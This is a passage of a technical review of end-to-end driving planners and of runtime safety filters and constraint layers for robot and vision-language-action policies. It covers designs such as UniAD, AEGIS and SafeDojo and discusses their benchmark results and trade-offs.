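Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, presented an influential early design called UniAD. It turns images from several cameras into a grid of learned features that represents the scene from above, known as bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. Its modules communicate mainly through "queries", which are lists of learned numbers that each represent something like a vehicle or a lane. Small decoders turn the queries into outputs that people can read:

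- TrackFormer detects vehicles and pedestrians and follows them from frame to frame. It also keeps a query for the car itself.
- MapFormer outlines lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
- MotionFormer predicts several possible paths for each road user, taking account of the others and the map.
- OccFormer predicts which cells of a grid will be occupied at each future moment.
- The planner combines the car's own query with a navigation command such as "turn left", looks up the BEV features and outputs a trajectory $\hat\tau$.

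While the car is driving, an optimiser then moves the trajectory away from the cells that OccFormer marked as occupied:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\ \lambda_{\text{coord}}\|\tau-\hat\tau\|^2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O_t)$$

Here $\hat O_t$ is the predicted grid at time $t$, and $D$ grows as the trajectory nears an occupied cell. The two weights balance staying on the planned path against avoiding obstacles, so this step discourages collisions but does not forbid them.

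Hu and colleagues trained versions with different modules and tested their plans on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives:

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks, on separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner with tracking, map and motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five modules connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

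Most of the drop in collisions came when the occupancy module was added. Adding readable outputs on separate branches, without connecting them to the planner, made its plans slightly worse.

In a further test of the planner's sources of information, access to the BEV features reduced the collision rate at one second from 0.56% to 0.35% but made little difference at three seconds. The occupancy correction reduced the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but increased the plan's distance from the human driver's path at one second from 0.44 m to 0.54 m. UniAD therefore benefited from uninterpretable BEV features as well as human-readable occupancy predictions.

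These results are weak evidence of how well a policy drives, because the car in a recording never carries out the plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), as cited in *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that such scores barely change without camera input, since the car's speed and recent motion predict most of its path. In Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which the policy actually drives, UniAD scores 45.8 and succeeds on only 16.4% of routes, according to *UniTeD* (2026).

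### After UniAD

UniAD runs its modules largely in sequence. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) instead trains perception, prediction and planning side by side. The modules all read the same BEV features, and none depends on another's output. Weng and colleagues report a speed-up of nearly three times, partly because the car can switch off the readable modules while it drives. But modules that can be switched off this way are auxiliary outputs, with no effect on the trajectory.

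*DriveTransformer* (2025) keeps the parallel tasks but drops the dense bird's-eye-view grid as wasteful. *UniTeD* generates perception and planning queries together in one diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an answer over several steps. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) treats some prediction modules as removable, on the grounds that planning does not depend equally on all of them.

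Other recent planners have no readable description of the scene. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (Que, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOWP, a planner that reads camera images through 32 learned queries and trains without object or map labels. LOWP is competitive on nuScenes, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, which scores plans on recorded sensor data. *GGDriver* (2026) also plans without perception labels. UniAD's claim that a planner needs these intermediate tasks to perform well therefore looks doubtful, and safety and inspection are better reasons for keeping them.

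### What Waymo, General Motors and Mobileye propose

Waymo makes roughly this case for its Foundation Model. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic attributes and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers similar to UniAD's queries. A vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes around it are clear, this model can prompt the car to turn back. A decoder uses the outputs of the encoder and the vision-language model to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and generate trajectories. The cars run smaller models with a similar structure, trained to imitate the large one.

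The embeddings can carry details that a list of objects omits. Waymo says the readable descriptions alongside them support its validation layer's checks, make large-scale simulation more efficient, and supply feedback that a program can verify. For example, a simulator can move a cyclist by changing a few coordinates, and a scoring program can test whether the car's path crossed the edge of the road.

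General Motors has a similar plan, which it calls "compound AI". In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, explains that the trajectory generator receives embeddings as well as decoded tracks and a map. "Guardrails" then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM can also use the decoded scene in training, for instance to penalise collisions. Agarwal considers this better than putting guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end model, which would remain hard to inspect and validate. But if GM's generator relies mostly on the embeddings, its decisions will be almost as hard to explain as those of an ordinary end-to-end model.

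In *Autonomous decisions*, Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) divide a learned system's total error into two parts. Approximation error arises when the system's structure can't represent something that matters, and generalisation error arises when the system fits its training data but fails on new scenes. A readable "sensing state" containing road users and lanes adds some approximation error because it leaves things out, but it reduces the data the system needs to generalise.

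They illustrate the cost of relying on data with a car that fails once in a million hours, because of 1,000 rare situations that each occur once in a billion hours. A million such cars driving an hour a day would meet one of these situations daily. To make the car ten times safer, engineers would have to fix 900 of them, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say would take about three years. This is too optimistic even under their own assumptions, because each fix makes the next failure rarer. The expected time is

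$$1000\left(\frac1{1000}+\frac1{999}+\dots+\frac1{101}\right)\approx2300\ \text{days}$$

or more than six years. A compound system also has rare failures, though, so the calculation favours it only if the added structure removes many of them.

They also suggest that an end-to-end network can have two branches, one for control and one for the sensing state. A camera sees far more unusual farm vehicles at the roadside than directly ahead, so learning to detect all of them could teach the shared part of the network to recognise one before it ever blocks the lane. UniAD's separate branches did not help its planner, but this was one small experiment and is not conclusive.

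Mobileye's own products keep their components more separate than this. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says the company develops perception, planning and actuation independently, uses several kinds of sensor for redundancy, and writes its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules by hand instead of learning them. All three companies recommend the type of system they are building, and none of these posts compares it with an alternative trained on the same data.

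### When the action can bypass the readable part

The safety value of a readable quantity depends partly on whether the action follows from it. In most of these designs, information can also reach the planner another way:

| Design | Readable description | Other route to the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Objects, lanes, predicted paths, occupancy | Queries and BEV features, although the final correction uses the occupancy grid |
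| PARA-Drive | Objects, map, predictions | BEV features, which carry everything the planner uses |
| Waymo | Objects, attributes, road elements | Embeddings, with no published measure of their influence |
| General Motors | Tracks and map | Embeddings, which the generator receives directly |
| Mobileye's two-branch example | Sensing state | The shared network, which feeds the control branch directly |

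Mobileye's engineered system passes through the sensing state, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz would allow an extra subsystem that bypasses this state to recover some of the information lost there.

Such a bypass weakens the safety argument because it stops engineers from testing the planner on its own. Whatever the design,

$$P(\text{crash})\le P(z\text{ wrong})+P(\text{crash}\mid z\text{ right})$$

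If the planner uses only $z$, engineers can estimate the first term by comparing perception with labelled recordings. They can estimate the second by feeding the planner millions of artificial object lists, without any camera images. If the planner also receives an embedding $e$, two scenes with identical object lists can produce different trajectories. The second term then depends on every value of $e$ that can accompany a correct $z$, so engineers need realistic sensor data again. Waymo's simulator can generate synthetic camera and lidar data, which helps, but the tests then also depend on how realistic those data are.

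Guo and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. If drivers in the recordings often slowed down near a particular building, a planner could learn to brake for the building instead of the car ahead. To detect such habits, their audit removes one object's query at a time and measures how far the plan moves:

$$r_i=\|f(Q,e)-f(Q_{\setminus i},e)\|$$

Here $Q$ is the full set of queries, $Q_{\setminus i}$ is the same set with query $i$ replaced by a neutral one, and $e$ contains the car's own speed and motion. The audit flags any object that has a large influence but is physically irrelevant given its distance, motion and position.

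In SparseDrive, a successor to UniAD, relevant road users influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in individual frames an irrelevant object sometimes moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the flagged objects changed the standard nuScenes scores by less than 0.1 m, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

The audit leaves the question about bypasses partly open, because removing a query removes both the readable position and the learned features stored with it. A stricter test would move the decoded position and keep the features fixed. In PARA-Drive, this wouldn't affect the plan, because the planner never receives the decoded position.

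A bypass can also prevent an accident. Hu and colleagues show cases where UniAD's plan stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed an object or misjudged its heading. An engineer reading the log would see a car avoiding something that isn't on the object list. The bypass seems to have improved the driving but made the log a worse explanation of it.

But more information doesn't always improve driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that planners with access to detailed BEV features learned misleading correlations. Hiding parts of the BEV grid from the planner improved driving in simulation, even when the researchers hid them only during the test. Merging neighbouring cells into blocks of up to four by four also helped. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) also restricts what the planner receives, giving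 it features of individual objects and map elements. It derives extra training signals from the perception outputs as well. Neither method makes the planner depend only on readable quantities, but both suggest that a narrower interface can help a policy generalise.

An independent checker can compare a trajectory with the object list regardless of how the planner produced the trajectory, so a bypass inside the planner doesn't affect the comparison. The checker still needs a correct list, and it may not get one if the list and the trajectory come from the same encoder.

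### A constraint as the last layer of the network

Engineers can also put the safety constraint inside the network. A CBF filter replaces a disallowed command with the nearest allowed one, a step called projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two ways to train a policy with projection. The training software can treat the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns about corrections only from their results, or it can treat the filter as the policy's last layer and pass the error signal back through it.

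For one linear limit, $a\cdot u\le b$, the layer changes an unsafe request $u_\pi$ as follows:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=u_\pi-\frac{a\cdot u_\pi-b}{\|a\|^2}\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial u_{\text{safe}}}{\partial u_\pi}=I-\frac{aa^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

The derivative is zero in the direction of the limit. The robot near the wall requests 1.0 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways, but its forward limit is 0.6 m/s. Training can still adjust the sideways speed, but a small change in the forward request does not change the output. Forward requests of 0.7 and 5 m/s produce the same command, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls "action aliasing". If the best forward speed is 0.5 m/s, the policy receives no signal to slow down.

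Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, deal with this by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\|u_{\text{safe}}-u_{\text{expert}}\|^2+0.1\,\|u_\pi-u_{\text{expert}}\|^2$$

In the wall example, the derivative of the first term with respect to the forward request is zero, but that of the second is $2\times0.1\times(1.0-0.5)=0.1$, so training gradually reduces the request.

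Their layer handles constraints in the shape of an ellipsoid, $g(u)=(u-v)^\top M(u-v)\le1$, where $v$ is the centre and $M$ sets the size and shape. Computing the nearest point on an ellipsoid normally takes an iterative search, and an approximate answer can fall just outside. Findeisen and colleagues start at the centre, which is safe, and take a fixed number of steps towards the request:

$$u^{(\ell+1)}=u^{(\ell)}-\gamma_\ell\Big[u^{(\ell)}-u_\pi+2m\,g(u^{(\ell)})^{k_\ell-1}M(u^{(\ell)}-v)\Big]$$

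The difference $u^{(\ell)}-u_\pi$ pulls the command towards the request, and the last term pulls it back towards the centre. In the flight tests the exponent $k_\ell$ rises by one at each step, which concentrates the backward pull near the edge. If $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$, the command stays inside the ellipsoid after every step provided that

$$m\ge\frac{\max\big(0,\sqrt{g(u_\pi)}-1\big)}{2\lambda_-},\qquad 0<\gamma_\ell\le\frac{1}{1+(4k_\ell-2)\,m\lambda_+}$$

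The proof holds for any request, whichever network produced it. The formula uses only additions and multiplications once the coefficients are set, and training can differentiate through each step.

Stopping early is safe but can limit the machine more than necessary. Suppose a drone may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² forward and 0.5 m/s² sideways, with an elliptical limit between them, and the policy outputs a command of 1.5 m/s² straight ahead. The exact answer is 1.0 m/s², but with the smallest permitted $m$ and the largest steps, the layer reaches 0.5 m/s² after one step, 0.63 after two and only about 0.90 after ten.

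Findeisen and colleagues tested a ten-step layer on a simulated drone flying through mazes. The policy learned from about 83,000 actions by an expert controller that could use the map. They made 108 flights in narrow, unfamiliar mazes for each combination of training method and data:

| Goals reached / wall contacts | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and flown with the layer | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
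| Trained with the layer, flown without it | 78 / 6 | 54 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| Trained without the layer, flown with it | 60 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |
| Trained and flown without the layer | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

Training through the layer helped a lot with the smallest dataset. In one maze, adding the layer afterwards made the drone stop at a bend, while the policy trained with the layer kept enough forward acceleration to continue. With more data, adding the layer afterwards worked slightly better. These mazes were a weak test of the layer's effect on safety, since the ordinary policy didn't hit a wall there even without it. In 1,296 further flights, an ordinary policy trained on the smallest dataset hit a wall 18 times, and adding the layer prevented every contact.

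The policy can also come to rely on the constraint. When Findeisen and colleagues switched off the layer after training with it, the drone reached fewer goals at every dataset size, and with the smallest dataset it hit a wall six times. The layer also needs a map to calculate each ellipse. Gusts of wind sometimes pushed the drone out of its planned region even though every command satisfied the constraint.

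### Correcting a robot's actions while the model generates them

Some VLAs produce a chunk of actions by flow matching. They start with random numbers and use a learned network to move them, in about ten steps, towards a plausible sequence of movements. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, insert a safety correction into every step, without retraining the VLA:

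1. The VLA refines the whole chunk of ten actions.
2. The software adds up the movements to predict where the gripper would be after each action.
3. It calculates $B_j$, the gripper's distance from the nearest obstacle beyond a 1 cm margin, at each predicted position.
4. If any position breaks the condition $B_j\ge0.1\,B_{j-1}$, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies it throughout.
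5. The VLA receives the corrected chunk and refines it again.

This works much like a CBF filter, but it covers the next ten actions. Suppose the gripper must be 5 cm further to the left by the tenth action to miss a bottle. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squares, adds 0.5 cm of leftward motion to each action. A filter that checked only the next action might have to make most of the correction at the end. Later refinements can also adapt the rest of the movement to the correction.

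English and colleagues compared their method with AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA*, on simulated tasks with added obstacles. The unfiltered VLA avoided collisions in 18.7% of trials and completed the task in 50.9%. These figures rose to 77.9% and 68.1% with AEGIS, and to 82.8% and 81.6% with their method, which makes corrections during generation. The largest improvement over AEGIS was on long tasks, where the success rate was 76.8% instead of 43.8%. Trials with their method took about 14% more time steps on average than trials with AEGIS.

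The paper doesn't report the safe success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task without a collision. Its separate figures for task success and collision avoidance mean the rate must be between 64.4% and 81.6% for its method. The test also used exact obstacle positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. The optimiser corrects the chunk after the VLA's last refinement, so the remaining collisions probably come largely from simplifications in the optimiser's collision model, which treats obstacles as spheres and ignores every part of the arm except the gripper.

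A filter added afterwards is easier to keep separate from the policy. Corrections during generation have to run inside the VLA's loop, so a crash or timing fault there can stop both the policy and the corrections. Findeisen and colleagues' layer has a proof that covers any request, but they plan to put the policy and the layer on one chip as a single network, which would expose both to the same hardware faults. Engineers can still place an ordinary filter after either system, where it should intervene less often.

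## Does filtering make robots safer, and what does it cost the task?

A robot arm that stops at the first obstacle never hits anything, but it doesn't finish its job either. A test of a safety filter therefore has to report both the share of trials without a collision, $A$, and the share in which the robot completes the task, $S$. When a paper leaves out the safe success rate, these two figures still limit it:

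$$\max(0,\ A+S-1)\ \le\ \text{safe success rate}\ \le\ \min(A,S)$$

A robot that avoids collisions in 70% of trials and completes the task in 70% could do both in anywhere from 40% to 70% of trials.

### How AEGIS finds an obstacle and steers around it

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues presented in December 2025, works with a VLA that needs no retraining. It first has to determine which object is the obstacle, because the gripper must be free to touch the bowl it is supposed to pick up. AEGIS works as follows:

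1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene, and outputs the name of the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton".
2. GroundingDINO, a network that locates objects from a written description, draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements convert the pixels in the box into points in space. A second depth camera behind the scene adds points on the far side of the object.
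4. Software removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% that lie farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. An optimiser finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.
6. A quadratic program corrects the VLA's velocity command to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

To measure the gap between the gripper and the obstacle, AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and calculates the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. The gap is the largest distance that any such plane gives, and AEGIS uses it as the barrier $h$.

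The filter leaves the VLA free for most of the movement. In simulation it runs 20 times a second with $\alpha=10$, and a command $u$ moves the gripper at $0.2u$ metres per second. If each component of $u$ is at most 1, the gripper approaches the obstacle along one axis at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the condition $\dot h\ge-10h$ has no effect until the gap is below 2 cm. But an error of 2 cm in the obstacle's position can be as large as the whole gap when the filter starts to act. Solving the quadratic program takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of a control cycle, so the filter's main drawbacks are in how the robot behaves.

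### Results in simulation

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which they made by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 simulated table-top tasks. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II it stands in the robot's path. The two levels give 32 scenarios with 50 trials each, or 1,600 trials in total. A collision doesn't end the trial, so the robot can knock something over and still complete the task.

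The figures for AEGIS in the previous section came from tests in which the gripper could move but not rotate. With rotation allowed as well, AEGIS changed the results of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, as follows:

| Group of tasks | Collision-free, without / with AEGIS | Task completed, without / with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% / 68.0% | 59.3% / 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% / 76.5% | 60.0% / 82.8% |
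| Object | 18.0% / 71.3% | 57.5% / 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% / 59.8% | 54.3% / 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |

The filter improved both figures in three of the four groups. An unfiltered gripper often knocks over the obstacle, which can then hide the object the robot is looking for, so preventing collisions also helps the robot finish the task. Hu and colleagues don't report the share of tasks that the robot completed safely, but it must have been at least 36.4% with AEGIS and at most 17.1% without it, so the filter more than doubled that share on this benchmark.

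The results are less encouraging on the long tasks, which require two placements in a row. When the gripper could rotate, AEGIS lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Its safe success rate could be anywhere from 6.1% to 46.3%, compared with at most 16.5% for the unfiltered policy. The tests with rotation are the better measure of the filter's effect on completion, because banning rotation mainly hurt the unfiltered policy. Without rotation, the unfiltered policy completed 35.8% of the long tasks, and AEGIS raised that to 43.8%.

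AEGIS still let the robot hit something in 31% of trials. Hu and colleagues attribute this mostly to naming the wrong object, misjudging its position, or discarding too many of its points. The filter also protects only the gripper, so another part of the arm can hit the obstacle. In other trials the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task. The filter had lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA's next commands were erratic. Videos of tests on a real arm, with two tasks and two obstacle levels, show similar behaviour, but the paper gives no trial counts.

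### A real arm that avoids every obstacle but rarely finishes

Huang and colleagues measured this side effect on a real arm with the sponge and drawer tasks described earlier. They placed an obstacle on the shortest path to the goal in every trial and used a filter modelled on AEGIS. They tested π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, each trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one of three types:

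- In the ordinary demonstrations, obstacles stood to the side and the demonstrator moved straight to the goal.
- In the varied demonstrations there was nothing to avoid, but the demonstrator took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- In the avoidance demonstrations an obstacle blocked the path, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side.

The table shows the safe success rate over 20 trials for each combination:

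| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter, but none of the policies hit anything in 240 trials with it. If we treat these 240 trials as one sample, the true collision rate is unlikely to be above about 1.2%, at least for these two tasks.

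The filter's effect on task completion depended heavily on the policy. If collisions are ignored, π0.5 with ordinary training completed the sponge task in 30% of unfiltered trials and the drawer task in 45%. The filter cut both to 5%, or one trial in 20. GR00T's completion rate fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task but rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task.

With 20 trials per condition, only large differences are meaningful. One success in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 25%, and 13 in 20 with a rate as low as 41%. These ranges don't overlap, so varied training clearly helped the filtered π0.5. The evidence for GR00T is weaker, and the trials can't show whether avoidance demonstrations are better than varied ones.

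### Why corrections lead to failure

A VLA learns which command to give in the situations its demonstrations cover. If the filter moves the gripper 10 cm to the left around a teacup, the camera images and the arm's posture may no longer resemble anything in the training data. The VLA's next command can then be wrong even though the cup is no longer in the way, and a wrong command can move the arm further from the states in the training data.

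Huang and colleagues describe this with three distributions of states. Let $p_0$ describe the states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ those in the additional ones and $p_S$ those that the robot reaches with the filter on. If a fraction $\beta$ of the training data is additional, the combined data has the distribution $p'=(1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu$. They measure the distance between two distributions as $d(p,q)=\int|p-q|$, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The triangle inequality then gives

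$$d(p',p_S)\ \le\ (1-\beta)\,d(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,d(p_\nu,p_S)$$

The additional demonstrations therefore make the training data more like what the robot experiences with the filter running, if they resemble that experience more closely than the ordinary demonstrations do.

Suppose every ordinary demonstration passes through the middle of the table, while the filter sends the gripper left in 45% of trials, right in 45% and through the middle in 10%. The distance between these two distributions is the sum of the differences in each route's share, $0.9+0.45+0.45=1.8$, so they barely overlap. Varied demonstrations that use each route a third of the time are 0.47 from the filtered distribution. If they make up three quarters of the data, as in the experiment, and ordinary demonstrations make up the rest, the distance from the combined data to the filtered distribution is 0.8.

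This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how far their demonstrations were from the filtered robot's states. They also treat $p_S$ as fixed, although a retrained policy gives different commands and so reaches different states.

Their other experiments are stronger evidence. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, the safe success rate on the sponge task rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle. Training π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task gave it a safe success rate of 65% on the drawer task, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone. The robot apparently learned something about recovering from detours that carried over to another task. With only 50 additional demonstrations, the two types of broader training still gave safe success rates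 of 60% and 50% on the sponge task, while ordinary training stayed at 5%.

Policies with better training still needed the filter to avoid collisions consistently. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the π0.5 policies on the sponge task, the policy with varied training stayed collision-free in 80% of familiar set-ups and the one with avoidance training in 65%. In new set-ups, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter, both policies remained collision-free throughout. They still completed at least 55% of trials safely with two obstacles in the way at once or an unfamiliar gooseneck object.

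### A comparison with training safety into the policy

*SafeDojo* (June 2026), which trains a VLA with a penalty for predicted collisions, rates AEGIS much less favourably. Its tests also use SafeLIBERO, but with OpenVLA-OFT as the base policy. Every method started from a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The methods that involved further training used only Level I for it, so Level II tested them on obstacle positions they hadn't seen. SafeVLA, another policy in the comparison, is also trained with a limit on expected safety violations.

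| Method | Level I: collision-free / completed / safe success | Level II: collision-free / completed / safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% / 52.1% / 39.0% | 70.6% / 52.1% / 43.4% |
| Base policy with AEGIS | 81.5% / 32.4% / 28.5% | 88.5% / 33.1% / 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% / 54.3% / 45.0% | 75.9% / 56.5% / 49.5% |
| *SafeDojo* | 72.8% / 64.5% / 53.3% | 73.8% / 57.0% / 49.6% |

The collision-free figures are averages over the 16 tasks at each level. AEGIS avoided the most collisions at both levels, so it made the robot safer. But it kept the robot from finishing so many tasks that the safe success rate fell below the unfiltered policy's.

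One reason the verdicts differ is that the base policies collided at different rates. In Hu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 hit something in 83% of trials, and many of these collisions ruined the task. The base policy in *SafeDojo* collided in 36% of trials at Level I, so the filter had fewer failures to prevent and more normal behaviour to disrupt. Training on particular safe paths may also have left the *SafeDojo* policy less able to recover when the filter pushed it off them. That would fit what Huang and colleagues found, although *SafeDojo* didn't test this explanation.

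Some of the individual results suggest that AEGIS was also intervening in the wrong places:

- When the robot had to put a milk carton in a basket at Level II, the unfiltered policy was already collision-free in 96% of trials and completed the task in 66%. AEGIS raised the first figure to 100% and cut the second to 8%.
- With orange juice at Level I, collisions became more common with the filter, rising from 36% to 60% of trials.
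- When the robot had to put a bowl on a cabinet at Level I, AEGIS eliminated all collisions and left the completion rate at 82%, so safe success rose from 62% to 82%.

The filter can work with this base policy. In the milk task, it must have changed many commands that weren't going to cause a collision, perhaps because its vision model identified the wrong object or its ellipsoid covered space that the gripper needed. A barrier around the right object shouldn't cause extra collisions, so errors in identifying or locating the obstacle probably explain some of the orange-juice result.

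The team that ran the comparison also has a competing method, so it had less reason than AEGIS's inventors to tune AEGIS carefully. The long tasks may have been unfair to AEGIS, since its trials apparently stopped at 500 steps while other methods were allowed more. But AEGIS still had the lowest safe success rate on the other 12 tasks at Level I, averaging 34.3%, compared with 40.7% for the base policy and 59.7% for *SafeDojo*'s policy.

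The evidence for *SafeDojo*'s own method is good at Level I but weak at Level II, where it beat SafeVLA by one trial out of 800. The method is also sensitive to the initial penalty weight on risk. On one Level I task, safe success was 38% with a weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The developers chose 0.2, and that task is part of the benchmark. At the selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well below the limit of 0.2, but the policy still hit something in 27% of Level I trials.

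In 10 trials of each of five tasks on real Franka arms, the safe success rate was 70% for *SafeDojo*'s policy, 36% for SafeVLA, 16% for AEGIS and 10% for the base policy. *SafeDojo*'s lead over AEGIS is large even for such a small sample. However, the base policy never completed either of the two stacking tasks, and a filter like AEGIS can't add that missing skill. Further training can improve both skill and caution, so this comparison doesn't measure safety alone.

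Developers can combine the two methods. A policy with better training should need fewer corrections, and a filter could stop some of its remaining collisions. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring to its method but reports no trials of the trained policy with AEGIS. In the closest test, by Huang and colleagues, the combination worked well, but they changed the demonstrations and didn't use reinforcement learning.

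### Correcting a whole sequence, or only slowing down

Filters can also try to disturb the policy less. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, argue that correcting each command separately can make an arm jerk back and forth, because a VLA plans its actions in chunks. Their filter adjusts the whole chunk after the VLA has produced it:

$$\min_{u,\ \xi\ge0}\ \sum_k\|u_k-u_k^{\text{VLA}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_k\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2+\rho\sum_k\xi_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)h_k-\xi_k$$

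The second term penalises sudden changes from one command to the next, and $\rho$ is the weight on the penalty for relaxing the safety condition by the slack $\xi_k$.

The penalty $\rho$ on each centimetre of shortfall determines how far the filter will change a command to prevent a collision. Suppose a single command must change by $c$ centimetres to be safe, and ignore the smoothing term. The filter chooses the change $x$ that minimizes $x^2+\rho(c-x)$, which is $x=\rho/2$ when that is less than $c$. With $\rho=4$, the filter makes corrections of up to 2 cm in full. If the command needs to change by 3 cm, the filter still changes it by 2 cm and leaves a shortfall of 1 cm. Engineers can set $\rho$ much higher, but the filter will still fall short whenever the command needs to change by more than $\rho/2$.

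Cui and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real arm that had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The unfiltered arm knocked the bottle over, and the filtered arm went around it. They describe one scenario and give no success rates, so the demonstration illustrates the method more than it tests it.

Their larger experiments, on VLAs without a filter, suggest that filtering can help much more when a policy hasn't been trained to avoid obstacles. After training on collision-free demonstrations, π0.5 completed 58.0% of trials with stationary table-top obstacles, and only 2.7% ended in a collision. The other 39% failed for different reasons, such as hesitating until time ran out or picking up the wrong object, so even a perfect filter could have raised the success rate by no more than about 3 points. After training without obstacles, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of trials.

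Path-consistent braking, which Römer and colleagues proposed in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), keeps the robot close to the path that the policy chose. According to Huang and colleagues, this limits how much the robot's states differ from the training data but can't take the robot around an obstacle on that path. It suits cases where a person crosses the robot's path, because the robot can slow down, wait and carry on. Huang and colleagues didn't test it in their own trials, but a fixed obstacle always blocked the way there, so a robot that could only brake would have stopped safely and never reached the basket.

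### Learning from the filter's corrections

Zhou and colleagues used the safety controller's corrections as training data, in a method they call policy repair. In its simplest form, the software records every state and the command the machine carried out under the safety controller's supervision, then fine-tunes the policy to reproduce those commands. It repeats this until the safety controller no longer intervenes or a set number of rounds has passed.

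These recordings come from the states that the corrections lead to, unlike Huang and colleagues' demonstrations. They also stay current because each round uses the latest version of the policy. The method needs access to the policy's weights but not to the original training data.

A correction only has to be safe, so it may not help the robot complete its task. If the safety controller always stops the arm in front of a cup, a policy that copies it will learn to stop there too, and will fail at the task even though it no longer needs correcting. A person can demonstrate a way around the cup, which the correction does not show. To reduce the loss of performance, Zhou and colleagues search for the safe trajectories that the original policy would have been most likely to produce, and train on those instead. They report that the repair worked in several case studies, including a simulated drive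 in which the safety controller had only an approximate model of the car.

Repair can also save computing time, because a policy that stays safe in the controller's simulation rarely makes the controller solve the optimisation problems. The simulation still takes time, and a network that needs 5 milliseconds per command needs 100 milliseconds to look 20 steps ahead.

### Moving obstacles, clear paths and traffic

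Almost all these filter tests used stationary obstacles. With AEGIS's settings, an obstacle moving towards the gripper at 0.2 m/s would close a 2 cm gap in a tenth of a second, or two control cycles. In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, moving obstacles reduced the success rate of an unfiltered OpenVLA-OFT from 65.3% to 41.3%, while π0.5 did about as well as before. These figures don't show how a filter would have changed either result.

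Huang and colleagues also blocked the path in every trial, so they couldn't measure how often the filter interferes when the way is clear. If a warehouse robot met a dangerous obstacle once in a thousand movements, a filter that spoiled 2% of the other 999 would cause about 20 failures for every collision it prevented. The collision figures don't reflect severity either, since a light touch on a milk carton counts the same as a blow that breaks a glass.

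There is even less evidence for cars, since neither Waymo's posts nor Autoware's documentation compares a planner with and without its checking layer. A useful test would run the same learned planner on the same simulated routes with and without a rule-based safety layer, in traffic that reacts to the car it drives. It should count completed routes and every type of collision, because a layer that brakes too readily can prevent a frontal crash but cause a rear-end one.

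## What a check on commands cannot detect

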